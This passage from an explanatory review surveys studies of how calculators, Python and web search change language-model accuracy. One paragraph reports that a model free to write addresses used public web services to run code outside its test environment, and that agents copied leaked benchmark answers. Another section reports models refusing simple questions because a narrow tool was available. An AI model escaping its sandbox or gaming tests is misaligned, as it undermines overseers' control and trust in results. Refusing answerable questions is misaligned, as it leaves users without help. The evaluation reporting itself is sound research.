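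Python's perfect score depended on being given expressions it could already run. To answer a question about receipts, a person or a model first has to turn it into an expression. Once the expression exists, there is little reason to have a language model work through it one operation at a time. Garimella and colleagues recommend ordinary code when the procedure is known in advance, and a model that calls exact tools when it isn't.

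### Sums inside financial documents

One model had to find what percentage of a restaurant company's gains from selling restaurants came as cash. It set up the correct calculation, (1,280 / 1,366) × 100, but gave the result as 93.2% instead of 93.7%. A calculator is well suited to catching this kind of error, and Tan, Seng and colleagues built one at American Express for that purpose (*Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering*, 2025).

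In Tan and colleagues' method, the model first answers by chain of thought. In a second request, the same model extracts the calculations from that answer, and Python evaluates them. In a third, the model receives its earlier answer along with the correct results, and gives a final answer. Tan and colleagues compared this method with chain of thought alone, and with having the model write a Python program for the whole question. They tested two unnamed models, an open one with 70 billion parameters and a stronger closed one, on two sets of questions about financial reports, TATQA and FinQA.

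| Method | TATQA, weaker model | TATQA, stronger model | FinQA, weaker model | FinQA, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.8% | 84.4% | 63.8% | 74.0% |
| Python program | 81.2% | 92.1% | 70.2% | 71.6% |
| Chain of thought, then calculator | 83.4% | 90.2% | 72.0% | 75.0% |

The calculator added an average of 9.4 points for the weaker model and 3.4 for the stronger one across both sets. Nearly all of the benefit was on questions with decimal answers. On TATQA, the weaker model rose from 61.2% to 79.7% on decimal answers, but only from 86.9% to 87.9% on whole numbers. This is consistent with the calculator fixing arithmetic, since subtracting one whole number from another is much easier than calculating a percentage.

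The calculator method also gives the model a second look at its answer, which might have helped by itself. Tan and colleagues also tested this by having each model criticise its first answer and try again without a calculator. Average accuracy fell slightly for both, so the improvement seems to come from the calculator's exact results.

On FinQA the stronger model gained only one point, about nine questions out of 883, which could easily be chance. A quarter of its answers were still wrong after Python checked the calculations. The model may have chosen the wrong row of a table or misunderstood the question, which a calculator can't detect. For this model, writing a complete program did worse than plain chain of thought on FinQA but was the best of the three methods on TATQA.

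### A calculator on the web

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tedious jobs in a web browser, such as adding up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. It ran each agent on 215 calculation tasks with and without the address of an online calculator, which the agent could open like any other web page.

Claude Sonnet 4 used the calculator 118 times and scored 33.0% both with and without it. GPT-5 used it twice, and its score fell from 50.2% to 47.4%, a difference of about six tasks. Two uses can't account for that drop, so most of it must come from ordinary variation between runs or from the extra instruction, and a gain of similar size would have been equally weak evidence that the calculator helped.

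Miyai and colleagues suggest that the calculator made little difference because models rarely tried to use it. That fits GPT-5 but not Claude Sonnet 4. A better explanation for Claude is their other observation, that agents often used the calculator for sums simple enough to do without it. Agents also had to leave the page with the numbers each time they used it.

Arithmetic errors seldom caused GPT-5's failed runs. It miscounted posts, forgot to sort by date, or stopped before it had seen all the pages, and a calculator can't make up for items the agent never found. In one task that involved averaging over more than 100 categories, its only mistake was in the second decimal place.

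More reasoning helped much more than the calculator did. On the calculation tasks in a smaller sample, GPT-5 scored 17.4% when Miyai and colleagues set it to reason briefly and 52.2% at its default setting. Longer reasoning also uses more tokens, but it can reduce mistakes in finding and keeping track of the numbers.

### Long numbers, long sums and the strongest models

A calculator still helps strong models when the numbers are very long or there are very many of them. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. Every model without a tool, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, became much less accurate as the numbers grew. At 20 digits, most already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the exception, though it still made occasional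 mistakes because it either didn't run any code or copied the result incorrectly.

In most of the errors made without a calculator, the model either lined up the two numbers wrongly, as if one had an extra zero at the end, or made a mistake about carrying a 1 in a column where the digits added up to 9 or 10. About a fifth of columns are of this second kind. For some models, the mistakes in these columns were roughly independent, so the chance of getting them all right is roughly the product of the chances of getting each one right. If such a model got 2% of these columns wrong and made no other errors, it would add two 20-digit numbers correctly about 92% of the time and two 100-digit numbers about 67% of the time.

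Numbers with 20 digits are rare in everyday tasks and absent from GSM8K. To test arithmetic more directly, Wu and colleagues used GSM-Hard, which puts large numbers into GSM8K's school problems. In one problem, for example, a robe needs 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre.

A long list of small numbers is a more common difficulty. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of common words, each with a value between −99 and 99. They asked the models to look up a list of words and add their values in a single reply, without tools. The longest list that each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that answered without writing out any reasoning failed beyond about six words.

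In the web chores, Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors noticeably more often when it had to add or multiply more than fifteen numbers.

For long sums, the way an agent uses the calculator matters as much as whether it has one. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies that it got about 99.99% of the steps right. If an agent made a separate call for each of the 2,176 additions and 99.9% of calls succeeded, it would get the total right only 11% of the time. A short program that adds up the whole list needs one call, and its risk of error hardly grows with the length of the list.

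All these limits come from models released in 2025, and newer models can probably exceed them without tools. Figures from June 2026 show that the strongest models still benefit from tools, but not how much of the benefit comes from calculation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions across many subjects, R&D World (2026) lists these scores without and with tools: 41.4% and 52.2% for GPT-5.5, 49.8% and 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 59.0% and 64.5% for Claude Mythos 5. The model with the highest unaided score gained the least. That fits the theory, since it had fewer errors to fix, but three models from two companies are limited evidence.

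Python made a larger difference on a set of 100 real-world tasks with PDF documents. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of these tasks in the standard test, 72.7% with an internal harness (software that organises the model's work) and 87.6% with Python tools. Arithmetic is probably only a small part of what Python adds there, because Python, unlike a pocket calculator, can also open a file, extract a table and search hundreds of pages.

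## Comparisons with and without search

Unlike a calculator given the right expression, a search engine given a sensible query may return an irrelevant page, an outdated one or nothing, and the model has to judge what it receives. The results of comparing models with and without search therefore depend on both the quality of the retrieved text and how the model uses it. Some questions also have no answer to find, which is rare in arithmetic tests.

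An early study, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), turned facts from the public database Wikidata into questions and measured how popular each subject was. Retrieved text helped on obscure facts but could hurt on well-known ones, which fits the earlier calculation of repaired and spoiled answers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the popularity level at which retrieval stops helping has probably changed.

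### Questions with no answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, compared nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. They define over-searching as searching when it can't improve the response, either because the model already knows the answer or because there is none. Since over-searching is hard to identify in a single run, they look across a whole test set for rising cost with little or no gain in accuracy. They accept that how much searching is too much depends on the use, because a legal researcher may want exhaustive coverage and someone in casual conversation wants a quick reply.

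The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which can mean admitting ignorance, asking for clarification or pointing out a false assumption. Xie and colleagues matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar meaning and length. The table gives the averages for the nine models.

| Type of unanswerable question | Example | Answerable counterpart | Right answers, without → with search | Right abstentions, without → with search |
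|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |
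| All | | | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |

Search raised accuracy on answerable questions for every model. The smallest models gained most. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 43.3% to 64.2%, while Kimi-K2, a much larger open model, rose from 62.2% to 72.5%. The gain was smallest on the group of questions that models already answered best without search.

Xie and colleagues report that abstention fell by 12.8% on average with search, a relative change equal to 7.0 percentage points. More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models went from 52.7% to 50.2% on average. Seven of them got worse and one, Kimi-K2, improved slightly, so the decline is probably real, but it is small next to the eight models' average gain of 12.6 points on answerable questions.

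If wrong responses to answerable and unanswerable questions are equally harmful, search would lower the overall accuracy of those eight models only when more than about 83% of questions were unanswerable. Few users ask unanswerable questions that often. But an invented answer can do more harm than an admission of ignorance, and in that case the threshold would be lower.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each response as an abstention or not, and it agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 responses. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, it labeled a response an abstention when the human didn't. Such errors may largely cancel when the same model grades both conditions, but they make a difference of two or three points hard to interpret.

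All nine models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models can be more or less willing to answer for reasons unrelated to search. Anthropic reports that, when answering factual questions without tools, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

### The president in 2075

Xie and colleagues illustrate over-searching with the question "Who will be the president of the United States in 2075?" A model without search replies that no one knows, while a model with search starts reasoning about what it needs to find out and uses about 2,000 tokens. The first reply is already correct, so no tool is needed. No page can contain the answer, so a search has zero utility at best, and negative utility if the model repeats a prediction as fact.

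Their measure of cost, tokens per correctness, puts a number on the waste. It adds up the cost of all responses and divides by the number of correct ones, with a right abstention counting as correct. The cost of one response is

tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

Suppose the direct reply takes 20 written tokens and 100 read tokens, which cost 45 units. If the other model writes 2,000 tokens, reads 3,000 and searches twice, its response costs 3,750 units, about 83 times as much. If it then abstains, the result is the same as the direct reply's. If it names a president, the 3,750 units add to the total cost without adding a correct response. For most models in the study, answering an unanswerable question was the most expensive outcome.

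Runs from the study show that searching can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Kimi-K2, asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, correctly replied that nobody has verified any location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania. Qwen3-235B was asked about the rookie of the year at MAMA 2021, a Korean music awards show. Without search, it correctly said that the show has no such award, but after four searches it named a basketball player.

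A model can't always tell whether a question is about the future. One that finished training in 2025 can't tell from memory whether the 2030 World Cup has taken place, so it needs the current date to decide whether a search would help. Xie and colleagues removed some questions for a similar reason. One asked when a television character died, and it had been labelled "unanswerable" because the character was still alive at the time.

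Across the nine models, search doubled the average cost per correct response, from 382 to 765 units. The cost rose much more for GPT-4o-mini (from 176 to 828) than for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model (from 722 to 1,020). Unlike the cost-of-pass, the cost per correct response stays finite as long as the model gives at least one correct response.

The real increase is probably larger, because a search should count as more than 500 units. Xie and colleagues derive the 500 from prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices a search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. At the Sonnet 5.5 prices given earlier, it would cost as much as 1,000 output tokens.

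### Where extra searches stop helping

Xie and colleagues ran o4-mini with limits of 0 to 19 search turns to see how accuracy changes with the amount of search. In this test the model used its built-in search tool, so the costs are not comparable with those above. Overall accuracy is the average of the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Search turns allowed | Overall accuracy | Cost per correct response |
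|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 5 | 60.80% | 6,190 |
| 9 | 60.75% | 7,490 |
| 15 | 60.25% | 8,720 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

The first turn produced most of the gain, and overall accuracy was flat after the third. The later decline of 0.8 points is about ten questions, which could be chance. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and peaked at around seven turns, but abstention fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with up to 19 turns, so overall accuracy stayed flat. If every question had an answer, the best turn limit would be higher than three.

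Cost per correct response rose almost fivefold with the first turn, but the first search may still have been worthwhile. Each additional correct response cost about 69,000 units, or about 4 cents at Xie and colleagues' reference price. If every question used one search at the full price of half a cent, the figure would be about 23 cents. By the decision rule, a first search is worthwhile if a correct response is worth more than that. After the third turn, cost kept rising but accuracy did not improve on this test.

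More reasoning had a similar effect. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled its cost per correct response, from 517 to 1,492 units. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point, and abstention fell by 1.2 points. OpenAI's deep research version of the model, which is designed to run long searches, had the highest answer accuracy of the OpenAI configurations tested, but its cost per correct response was 38,900 units.

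Xie and colleagues also estimated how many searches were unnecessary. For each question that a model got right, they cut its searches short and made it answer, to find the smallest number that still gave a correct response. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% too many, but only about one extra search for every four questions. Some of the extra searches may have confirmed an uncertain answer, and there was no way to tell in advance that they would change nothing.

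These results come from short factual questions. A research problem that requires a chain of discoveries may need dozens of searches before the first useful one, so the gains from additional searches could level off much later.

### Poor sources and long conversations

Xie and colleagues gave six models four sources to search: Wikipedia from 2025, Wikipedia from 2018, a collection of web text without Wikipedia pages, and the live web. When the sources were poor, the models searched more, and their accuracy hardly changed.

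| Source | Right answers | Right abstentions | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

With the web text, each correct response cost 3.6 times as much as with current Wikipedia, and accuracy was slightly lower. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would have shown the small drop but not the higher cost. The seven-year-old copy of Wikipedia did nearly as well as the new one, which suggests that few of the questions depended on recent events. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether search helps with facts that appeared after the model's training, one of the main reasons to use it.

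Searching the live web produced the most correct answers and the fewest correct abstentions. Xie and colleagues suggest that the live web contains more direct answers but also more conflicting claims. Reference works and websites seldom record that something is unknown. Only 13 to 22% of the passages that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when all the retrieved passages contained such a sign, and less than 20% of the time when none did.

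Part of that difference may come from the questions, since a question is probably easier to recognise as unanswerable when many pages describe it that way. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question explaining why the information was unavailable, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suspect that the added documents often ranked too low for the search to return them, or that other passages outnumbered them.

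Earlier conversation turns also affected the response. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, Xie and colleagues placed up to eight other questions before the one they graded. The model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, while its abstention stayed level or improved slightly after a series of unanswerable ones. The cost per correct response rose with conversation length in every case, which is partly to be expected when each request includes all the earlier text.

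A short instruction did more for abstention than the added documents. With search, adding a warning to the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised the six models' abstention score from 50.2% to 60.2%, above the 52.5% they reached without search or the warning. Their answer accuracy fell from 71.4% to 69.9%, and their cost per correct response fell by a quarter. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised abstention to 63.4%, but one example was a question about who will be president in 2050, which closely resembles some of the test questions.

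### Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp

Current models often have two scores on Humanity's Last Exam, one with tools and one without. The exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, some with images. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI led its creation and described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The questions are meant to be hard for specialists and to resist a quick internet search, so the exam is likely to show a smaller benefit from search than ordinary research questions would.

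The scores in the table come from R&D World and Vellum, an AI software company, which both took them from the developers' own publications. The last column shows the gain divided by the share of questions the model got wrong without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 points | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
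| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

As with the three models compared earlier, stronger models gained less from tools. Tools also removed a smaller share of the stronger models' errors, so the questions they still got wrong may have been ones where looking something up or running code doesn't help much. Small differences between rows mean little, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and their scores without tools differ by 1.2 points.

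The table leaves out newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in areas such as coding, reasoning and vision, so current scores are probably higher.

The table can't show how much of each gain came from search. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's "with tools" setting included web search, page fetching, code execution and the ability to call tools from inside a program. Code can raise scores a great deal without search. On Chartography, a set of 100 tasks on reading unusual charts, Fable 5.1 rose from 42.6% to 86.2% when it could crop images and run code. Humanity's Last Exam also includes images, so some of the gain there may come from similar image processing. To isolate the effect of search, a developer would have to publish a third score, with code but no web access.

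The settings also vary between models. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question with tools, and software shortened its context every 50,000 tokens, according to a page of notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Fable 5.1 had a limit of 1 million tokens and no context shortening. The higher token limit may explain some of Mythos Preview's larger gain.

OpenAI's BrowseComp test asks questions whose short answers are easy to check but hard to find on the web. R&D World lists scores of 84.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 84.4% for GPT-5.5, 87.9% for Mythos Preview and 88.0% for Mythos 5. When several agents worked together, Opus 4.8 reached 88.5% and Mythos 5 reached 93.3%, which cut Mythos 5's errors by 44%. Extra effort can therefore still improve accuracy on questions this hard, at a level where o4-mini's accuracy on simple questions had long stopped rising. However, the scores are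 reported without the cost of the additional agents.

R&D World gives no BrowseComp scores without search, so its figures measure how well agents answer with search rather than how much search adds. Scores without search may not be close to zero, even though the answers are obscure. The subtitle of *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the possibility that search agents are "Just Verifying What They Already Know". A model that remembers an answer and looks it up to confirm it would get the same score as one that found it from scratch.

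Across these tests, search helps most when somebody has published the fact and the model is unlikely to have memorised it. It helps less when the model has already memorised the answer or when the reasoning is the hard part, and it can make answers worse when nobody has published the answer.

### Answers leaked on the web

An agent that searches the web during a test may find the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak. In the mildest, the search results include URLs that reveal the test's name or a question's number. In the second, the agent finds context related to the question, which can narrow the search. In the worst, it finds a page with both the question and the official answer, and only has to copy the answer.

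When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had Claude Opus 5 review every transcript for answers taken from such sites, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. A blocklist covers only the sites its makers know about, and a reviewer can miss a leak that isn't obvious from the transcript. Marking confirmed cases wrong can also lower the score slightly, because the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak.

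Anthropic also restricted the page-fetching tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. In earlier tests, it had found that a model free to write any address could use public web services to run its own code outside the test environment.

Leaks on the web raise only the score with search, so they exaggerate its benefit. Leaks into the training data can have the opposite effect, because a model that has memorised an answer gets it right without searching. Humanity's Last Exam has been public since early 2025, and Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so both kinds of leak are possible in the same comparison. Questions written after a model's training ended can't have leaked into its training data, but search could still find the answers once somebody posts them online.

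## Experiments that take the tool call apart

Comparing a model with and without a tool shows only the net effect of the answers the tool corrects and the answers it spoils. It doesn't separate the effect of the tool's output from the effect of having or calling the tool. Just having a tool can affect a model that never calls it, as happened with Phi4-mini and arithmetic tools. Researchers measure the two effects separately by adding the parts of a tool call one at a time.

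*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examines the parts of a tool call separately, using Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on 500 questions from GSM8K and 357 from HotpotQA. Each question came in five versions, the original and four with added sentences that stay on topic but don't help. In one of the four, a problem about the clips Natalia sold in April and May might also mention clips that Marcus sold to other customers. The other three add general background, paraphrases of the facts, or hearsay.

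### From free reasoning to a real tool

The main experiment has four conditions.

1. The model reasons in writing and answers without a tool.
2. It answers in the format of a tool-using agent, still without a tool.
3. It can call a tool, but the tool is a dummy that returns nothing useful.
4. It can call the real tool.

For GSM8K the tool is a calculator. For HotpotQA there are four tools, which search sentences, read sentences, compare values and calculate.

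Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K in the four conditions was 85.44%, 84.84%, 30.64% and 52.08%. By this reckoning the format cost 0.60 points, the calling procedure cost 54.20, and the calculator's results gave back 21.44:

−0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36 points

| Test and model | Free reasoning | Tool format, no tool | Dummy tool | Real tool | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 85.44% | 84.84% | 30.64% | 52.08% | −33.36 points |
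| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 91.40% | 78.56% | 50.92% | 75.76% | −15.64 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72% | 86.76% | 48.84% | 76.60% | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.79% | 70.92% | 56.69% | 72.32% | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.15% | 83.98% | 82.07% | 83.03% | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.06% | 85.66% | 84.87% | 86.44% | −0.62 |

The error counts that Zhang and colleagues report also show how many answers were repaired and how many were spoiled. Across the 2,500 versions of the GSM8K questions, Qwen3-4B with the calculator repaired about 117 of the 364 answers it got wrong by free reasoning and spoiled about 951 of the 2,136 it got right, so *r* in the earlier formula is 32% and *s* is 45%. GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA repaired about 79 answers and spoiled about 90. The net loss was only 0.62 points, but about 169 of the 1,785 answers changed, some of which would have changed on any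 second run.

The HotpotQA result is weak evidence about web search, because the model had the same text in all four conditions and the search tool could fetch hardly anything new. That limits the possible gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the loss is small because an imperfect call does less damage to a short factual answer than to a chain of calculations.

### The gap without distracting text

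Zhang and colleagues' own GSM8K scores don't support their description of the gap as a weakness of tool use in the presence of distracting text. On the unmodified questions, which they call the "base" version, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% by free reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator. That gap of 17.8 points is wider than the average of 13.2 on the four versions with added text. The gap was also wider on the unmodified questions for Qwen3-4B (39.8 points against 31.8) and slightly wider for Qwen3-32B (16.4 against 15.5).

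The distractor sentences mostly hurt reasoning without the calculator. Qwen3-4B fell from 91.0% to an average of 84.1% without the tool, but went from 51.2% to 52.3% with it. In a further condition, the agent received only clean text, and its GSM8K accuracy changed by +0.4, +4.0 and −0.6 points for the three models. So distractors don't cause most of these agents' failures at school arithmetic.

On HotpotQA, distractors may cause some of the harm. Qwen3-32B scored 0.8 points higher with tools than without on the original questions, but 1.6 points lower on average when the text had distractors. The 0.8-point gain is three questions out of 357, so it could easily be chance.

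### What the dummy calculator measures

The 54-point loss attributed to the calling procedure is probably an overestimate. The instructions require the agent to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not do any itself. With a dummy calculator, an agent that follows them can't finish the calculation, and one that uses the dummy's reply may give a wrong answer. This design counts both failures as protocol overhead, but neither would happen with a working tool.

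The lower bound of the estimate doesn't depend on the dummy. Qwen3-4B's score fell 32.76 points, from 84.84% in the tool format with no tool to 52.08% with the real calculator. If correct results do no harm on balance, the procedure must lower accuracy by at least that much, which puts the true loss between about 33 and 54 points. The same reasoning gives 10 to 38 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 3 to 28 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B loses 15.64 points overall, 12.84 of them at the format step, before it has any tool to call.

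A call that fetches nothing isn't always harmful. Some agents have a "think" tool, which only adds the agent's own notes to its context. Unlike the dummy calculator, it isn't supposed to return an answer. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), removing this tool lowered the score on visual puzzles from 57.50% to 51.75% and cut the cost by 32%. In *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), forcing GPT-4.1 to think before every step helped it on airline customer service but lowered its score on retail customer service from 63.48% to 52.46%.

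*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) describes a different control, tested on agents that write database queries. Removing a tool takes away both its function and the information it provides about the agent's surroundings, so the control replaces the tool with a read-only substitute that provides only the information. In some tests, removing the tool seemed to make no difference because two large effects cancelled out, and in others a tool that seemed indispensable did worse than the substitute.

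Zhang and colleagues' experiment also takes away written reasoning. Under the free-reasoning instructions, agents are told to calculate step by step before answering. Under the tool instructions, they are told to make calls, give a final answer and only then explain it briefly, too late for the explanation to improve the answer. In the runs used to train a later fix, the software also required a call at the start, and the GSM8K agents averaged at least one call per question in every condition with a tool. The experiment is therefore closer to forcing calls than to offering an optional calculator.

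*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it doesn't reason before a function call. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of 100 hard mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning. It solved only 10% when it had to submit each answer through a function call, and in practice it wrote nothing before the call. When the call was optional, it used the function on 8 problems and solved 57%. When it reasoned in one round and submitted the answer in the next, it solved 59%. The function did no mathematics, so the 50-point loss came entirely from how the model had to reply.

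### When the tool always returns the right answer

Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents with a tool that returned the correct final answer whatever query the model sent. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 52.08% to 89.20% for Qwen3-4B and from 75.76% to 93.40% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1-mini rose only from 76.60% to 82.24%, so even with the answer supplied it scored below the 90.72% it reached by free reasoning.

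The perfect tool may have caused some of those errors. If the model calls the tool to compute half of 48 as an intermediate step and the tool returns 72, the answer to the whole problem, the model may add 48 and output 120. The figures for GPT-4.1-mini fit this explanation. It averaged 2.15 calls per question and scored 76.4% on the paraphrased questions, while on the other versions it averaged about 1.2 calls and scored between 82.6% and 85.4%.

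Zhang and colleagues sorted each failed run with the ordinary calculator by its most visible symptom. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 58% of failures had too few successful calculations, 23% relied on irrelevant sentences, and 16% followed a wrong plan. In fewer than 1%, the model gave a wrong answer although the calculator's last result was right. The "irrelevant sentences" label is doubtful on the paraphrased questions, because a model that cites an accurate paraphrase gets the same label.

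The type of error doesn't show what caused it. For example, Qwen3-4B solved 80% of the questions in the "too few calculations" group when it reasoned without a tool, so it could usually work out which calculations to do. Zhang and colleagues assigned each failure to the first of the four conditions in which the model got that question wrong. Of Qwen3-4B's failures, 59% first appeared with the dummy tool, 21% in free reasoning, 11% in the tool format and 9% with the real calculator. The dummy tool's faults inflate the 59% figure too.

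A tool can be well worth its overhead on harder problems. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on puzzles in which they had to put a row of items in a given order through a series of swaps. When a puzzle needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17 to 42% by reasoning alone and 76 to 94% with an exact solver. With the solver, 6 to 24% of answers still failed because of errors in formatting, parsing or copying. Failures at that rate would lower accuracy on questions that a model already gets right 95% of the time, but on these puzzles the solver raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 34.8% to 93.6%.

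### Questions the model could already answer

The calculator gives back 21 points, but the agent still ends up behind. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to capability overlap, meaning that the model could already solve most of the questions the tool helped with. They count a question as helped by the tool if the agent got it right with the real tool and wrong with the dummy. Qwen3-4B had 673 such questions on GSM8K, and it also solved 603 of them (89.6%) by free reasoning. The overlap was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the calculator's gain therefore came from correcting errors that the calling procedure, or the dummy itself, had caused.

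Qwen3-4B solved 85.4% of all the GSM8K questions by free reasoning, so a random selection of questions would have shown an overlap of about 85%. The actual overlap is only four points higher, and for the other two models the gap is three to five points. This suggests that whether the calculator helped on a question had little to do with whether the model needed it.

HotpotQA is different for the two stronger models. Free reasoning solved 39 of Qwen3-32B's 58 helped cases (67%) and 32 of GPT-4.1-mini's 57 (56%), well below their overall scores of 84% and 87%. The search tools seem to have helped most on questions where the models were weak, but there were too few such cases to raise the net result above zero.

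A model can also get more answers right while reasoning less well. *From Proof to Program* (2025) tested models on 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. Access to Python raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 points. In side-by-side comparisons, however, the written reasoning was usually better without Python, and the reasoning became less coherent the more calls a model made. Mistakes shifted from arithmetic to logic and assumptions.

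### Tools that sit unused

Another way to isolate the effect of a tool is to offer one that can't help. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions in ten subjects, first with no tool and then with one from the same subject. For example, a model with a currency converter might be asked for the euro's currency code. Across the six models, the share of right answers fell from 98.2% without a tool to 63.5% with one.

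| Model | No tool | Unneeded tool available | Call rate | With an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

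Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 76 points but called the tool on fewer than 8% of questions, so tool calls can't explain most of the loss. When asked about an anemometer, it named the instrument correctly without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer.

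The last column shows the effect of a short instruction that tools are optional and don't restrict which questions a model may answer. The instruction brought the average back up to 88.0%, but it also made some models less likely to call a tool they needed. GPT-OSS 20B's call rate on questions that needed a tool fell from 94.4% to 72.4%.

Flash-Lite would have scored high on a test that measured only whether a model avoids irrelevant calls. This kind of loss varies widely between models and is avoidable, since a 20-billion-parameter open model shows very little of it.

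### Forced calls and formats in newer models

The three models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and some newer models no longer lose accuracy to the format alone. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with formats such as JSON, the structured text format that most tool calls use. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, including Qwen3-32B, which lost 5.8 points when asked for a format and 8.0 when software also enforced it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. Letting a model reason first and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss.

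Having to reply in JSON may still reduce accuracy on very hard problems. Fan found no loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard mathematics, but Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0%. With JSON, Opus missed ten problems it had otherwise solved and solved three it had otherwise missed, a difference that could be due to chance.

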